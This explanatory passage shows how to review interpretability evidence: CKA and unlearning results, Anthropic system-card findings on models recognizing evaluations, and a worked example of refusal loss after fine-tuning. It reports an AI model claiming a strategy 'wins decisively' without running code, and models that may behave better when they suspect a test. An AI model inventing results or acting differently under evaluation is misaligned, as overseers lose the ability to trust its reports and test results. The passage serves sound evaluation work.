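$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{25}{\sqrt{25}\,\sqrt{24+10^2}}=0.45.$$

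A reviewer could also simply compare the group's mean activation before and after.

The change in behaviour didn't amount to forgetting, though. Balaji and colleagues tested the text-unlearned models on 90 images that presented harmful text in more varied ways. LLaVA failed to refuse 69% of them, InstructBLIP 58% and IDEFICS 64%. Some of those responses were gibberish, and an automated safety classifier judged only 16%, 19% and 39% of responses unsafe, respectively. But human raters found that it missed 74% of the unsafe responses from unlearned models, so the true rates are probably higher.

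InstructBLIP had the earliest and deepest drops in CKA of the three models, but its harmful behaviour still came back. Its low CKA therefore didn't show that the knowledge was gone, just as a high CKA hadn't shown that unlearning failed to change behaviour. Better evidence of forgetting comes from serious attempts to recover the knowledge, such as prompting the model in other formats and languages or briefly retraining it on related material.

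### How Anthropic uses internal evidence

Developers now report evidence from inside their models in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic uses such evidence partly to study evaluation awareness in its Claude models, meaning whether a model recognizes when it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test might behave better in it than in real use.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) states that the model's internal representations appear "largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". The evidence is based on three directions, each computed by subtracting the average activations for one kind of prompt from those for another. One direction comes from a single pair of prompts, so there is no way to check whether other wordings would give the same direction. Anthropic combined the three scores and used AUROC to measure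 how well the combined score separated test transcripts from real coding sessions. It also asked the model how likely each transcript was to be a test.

Both methods separated completely artificial tests from real sessions, but they disagreed on more realistic tests. The probes couldn't distinguish tests adapted from real sessions, and the model's ratings did somewhat better. The model's ratings failed to distinguish invented scenarios in a real coding environment. Anthropic attributes the disagreement to the comparison sets. It compared the adapted tests with the original transcripts, some of which other models had written. The probes scored those transcripts higher for evaluation awareness than Sonnet 5's own sessions, while the model rated them lower.

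The agreement on artificial tests supports the claim that these tests differ from real sessions in ways the model's activations reflect. The probes might still be detecting style or subject matter, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may encode spurious concepts. This part of the card reports no intervention, so it doesn't establish that the measured directions affect what Sonnet 5 does.

In September, Anthropic used a different method for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights. Researchers used a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description. A Claude model looked for places where these descriptions differed from what Mythos 5.1 had written, and people reviewed the patterns it found. In one case, Mythos 5.1 could not run code but reported that a new strategy for a computer game "wins decisively"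 in its runs. The descriptions at those tokens included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

Anthropic concludes that none of the patterns indicates a significant misalignment concern. The sample limits this conclusion, because monitoring had already flagged the transcripts and all the activations came from an early version of the model. The descriptions are also hard to interpret without a control. A reader of the coding transcript could tell that the model hadn't run anything, so the description might only reflect information available in the context. Comparing it with the description from a matched session in which the model did run the code would show whether the description changes. Changing the activation and checking whether the model stops inventing results would test whether the information affects the answer. This part of the card includes neither an error rate for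 the descriptions nor an intervention.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of test transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A transcript scores 6 or more when a language model judges that the internal readouts connect suspicion of a test with a specific choice. According to cheema, the card for Mythos 5.2 gives little information about how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is reasonable, because a judge can find a plausible connection between a readout and a choice without knowing whether the tested model would have chosen differently if it had not suspected a test.

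Anthropic had tested this more directly with an earlier model. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, quotes an experiment in which researchers suppressed representations of evaluation awareness. The model then cooperated modestly more often with misuse and harmful instructions, while other results changed little. This suggests that ordinary tests may somewhat underestimate misuse in real settings. But the commentary also quotes another explanation. Thinking about whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, both in tests and in real use. If so, suppressing the representations removed a safeguard that would still be present in real use.

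Uncertainty about evaluation awareness also affects Anthropic's broader safety case. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues, based partly on the company's alignment tests, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, but lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### A worked review

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model on customer-service conversations and claims that this did not change how the model refuses harmful requests. As evidence, it reports that at layer 20 the refusal direction has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the original and CKA is 0.98, both computed from 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts.

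The reviewer starts with the wording. "How the model refuses" is a claim about mechanism, and customers will take it to mean that the model still refuses as reliably as before. The company's figures only describe the shape of the activations. The reviewer therefore writes down two claims that could fail a test:

- The fine-tuned model refuses harmful requests at most two percentage points less often than the original, including requests in the customer-service format.
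- The original refusal direction still controls whether the model refuses.

The reviewer next checks the invariances. Each token's embedding after fine-tuning has an average cosine of 0.999 with its embedding before, so the two models share coordinates and the cosine between their refusal directions is meaningful. The mean activation, which CKA ignores, has moved by only 3% of a typical activation's length.

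The reviewer then recomputes CKA with the correction for sample size and gets 0.976. The relative change $d_i$ has a median of 0.02 but is between 1.3 and 1.5 for 12 of the 1,000 prompts. A complete change on 12 prompts alone would give a CKA of $(1-0.012)^2$, or 0.976, so these prompts account for almost all of the drop. All 12 look like customer-service tickets with an order number at the top, and the test set contains no other tickets.

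Baselines change how both of the company's figures look. The reviewer estimates each direction from separate halves of the prompts. The original direction has a cosine of 0.96 with itself, the new one has 0.95 with itself, and the cosine between the two models is 0.93. Correcting for noise gives

$$\frac{0.93}{\sqrt{0.96\times0.95}}=0.97,$$

so the directions are nearly the same. For CKA, the reviewer fine-tunes five copies of the original model on encyclopaedia articles for the same number of steps. Their scores range from 0.994 to 0.997, which makes 0.976 unusually low.

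The reviewer runs the interventions on 400 new harmful prompts and another 200 written as customer-service tickets. If the original direction still controls refusal, ablating it should reduce refusals by about the same amount in both models, and ablating a random direction matched for the size of the change should have little effect.

| Prompts and intervention | Refusals, original model | Refusals, fine-tuned model |
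|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful prompts | 96% | 95% |
| Ordinary, refusal direction ablated | 8% | 10% |
| Ordinary, random direction ablated | 95% | 94% |
| Harmful tickets | 94% | 41% |
| Tickets, refusal direction added | 97% | 90% |
| Tickets, random direction added | 94% | 43% |

Both of the reviewer's claims hold on ordinary prompts. On tickets, however, refusals have fallen by 53 percentage points (margin of error about 8). Adding the refusal direction restores most of them, so the later layers still respond to it. The average value along that direction has dropped from 5.1 to 1.2 on harmful tickets but has hardly changed on ordinary harmful prompts. Fine-tuning has probably weakened whatever detects harmful requests written as tickets. Adding the direction all the time isn't a remedy, because the model then refuses 88% of harmless tickets too.

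The company expects 60% of harmful requests to arrive as tickets. The fine-tuned model would then refuse

$$0.4\times95\%+0.6\times41\%=63\%$$

of harmful requests, compared with 95% for the original. That is a drop of 32 points, far beyond the two-point limit, so the reviewer rejects the claim. The company may say that the model refuses ordinary harmful prompts about as often as before, and that the same direction at layer 20 still controls those refusals. It must also report the drop on tickets, and it should not deploy the model for customer service until it has fixed the problem and tested the new version on tickets that played no part in the fix.
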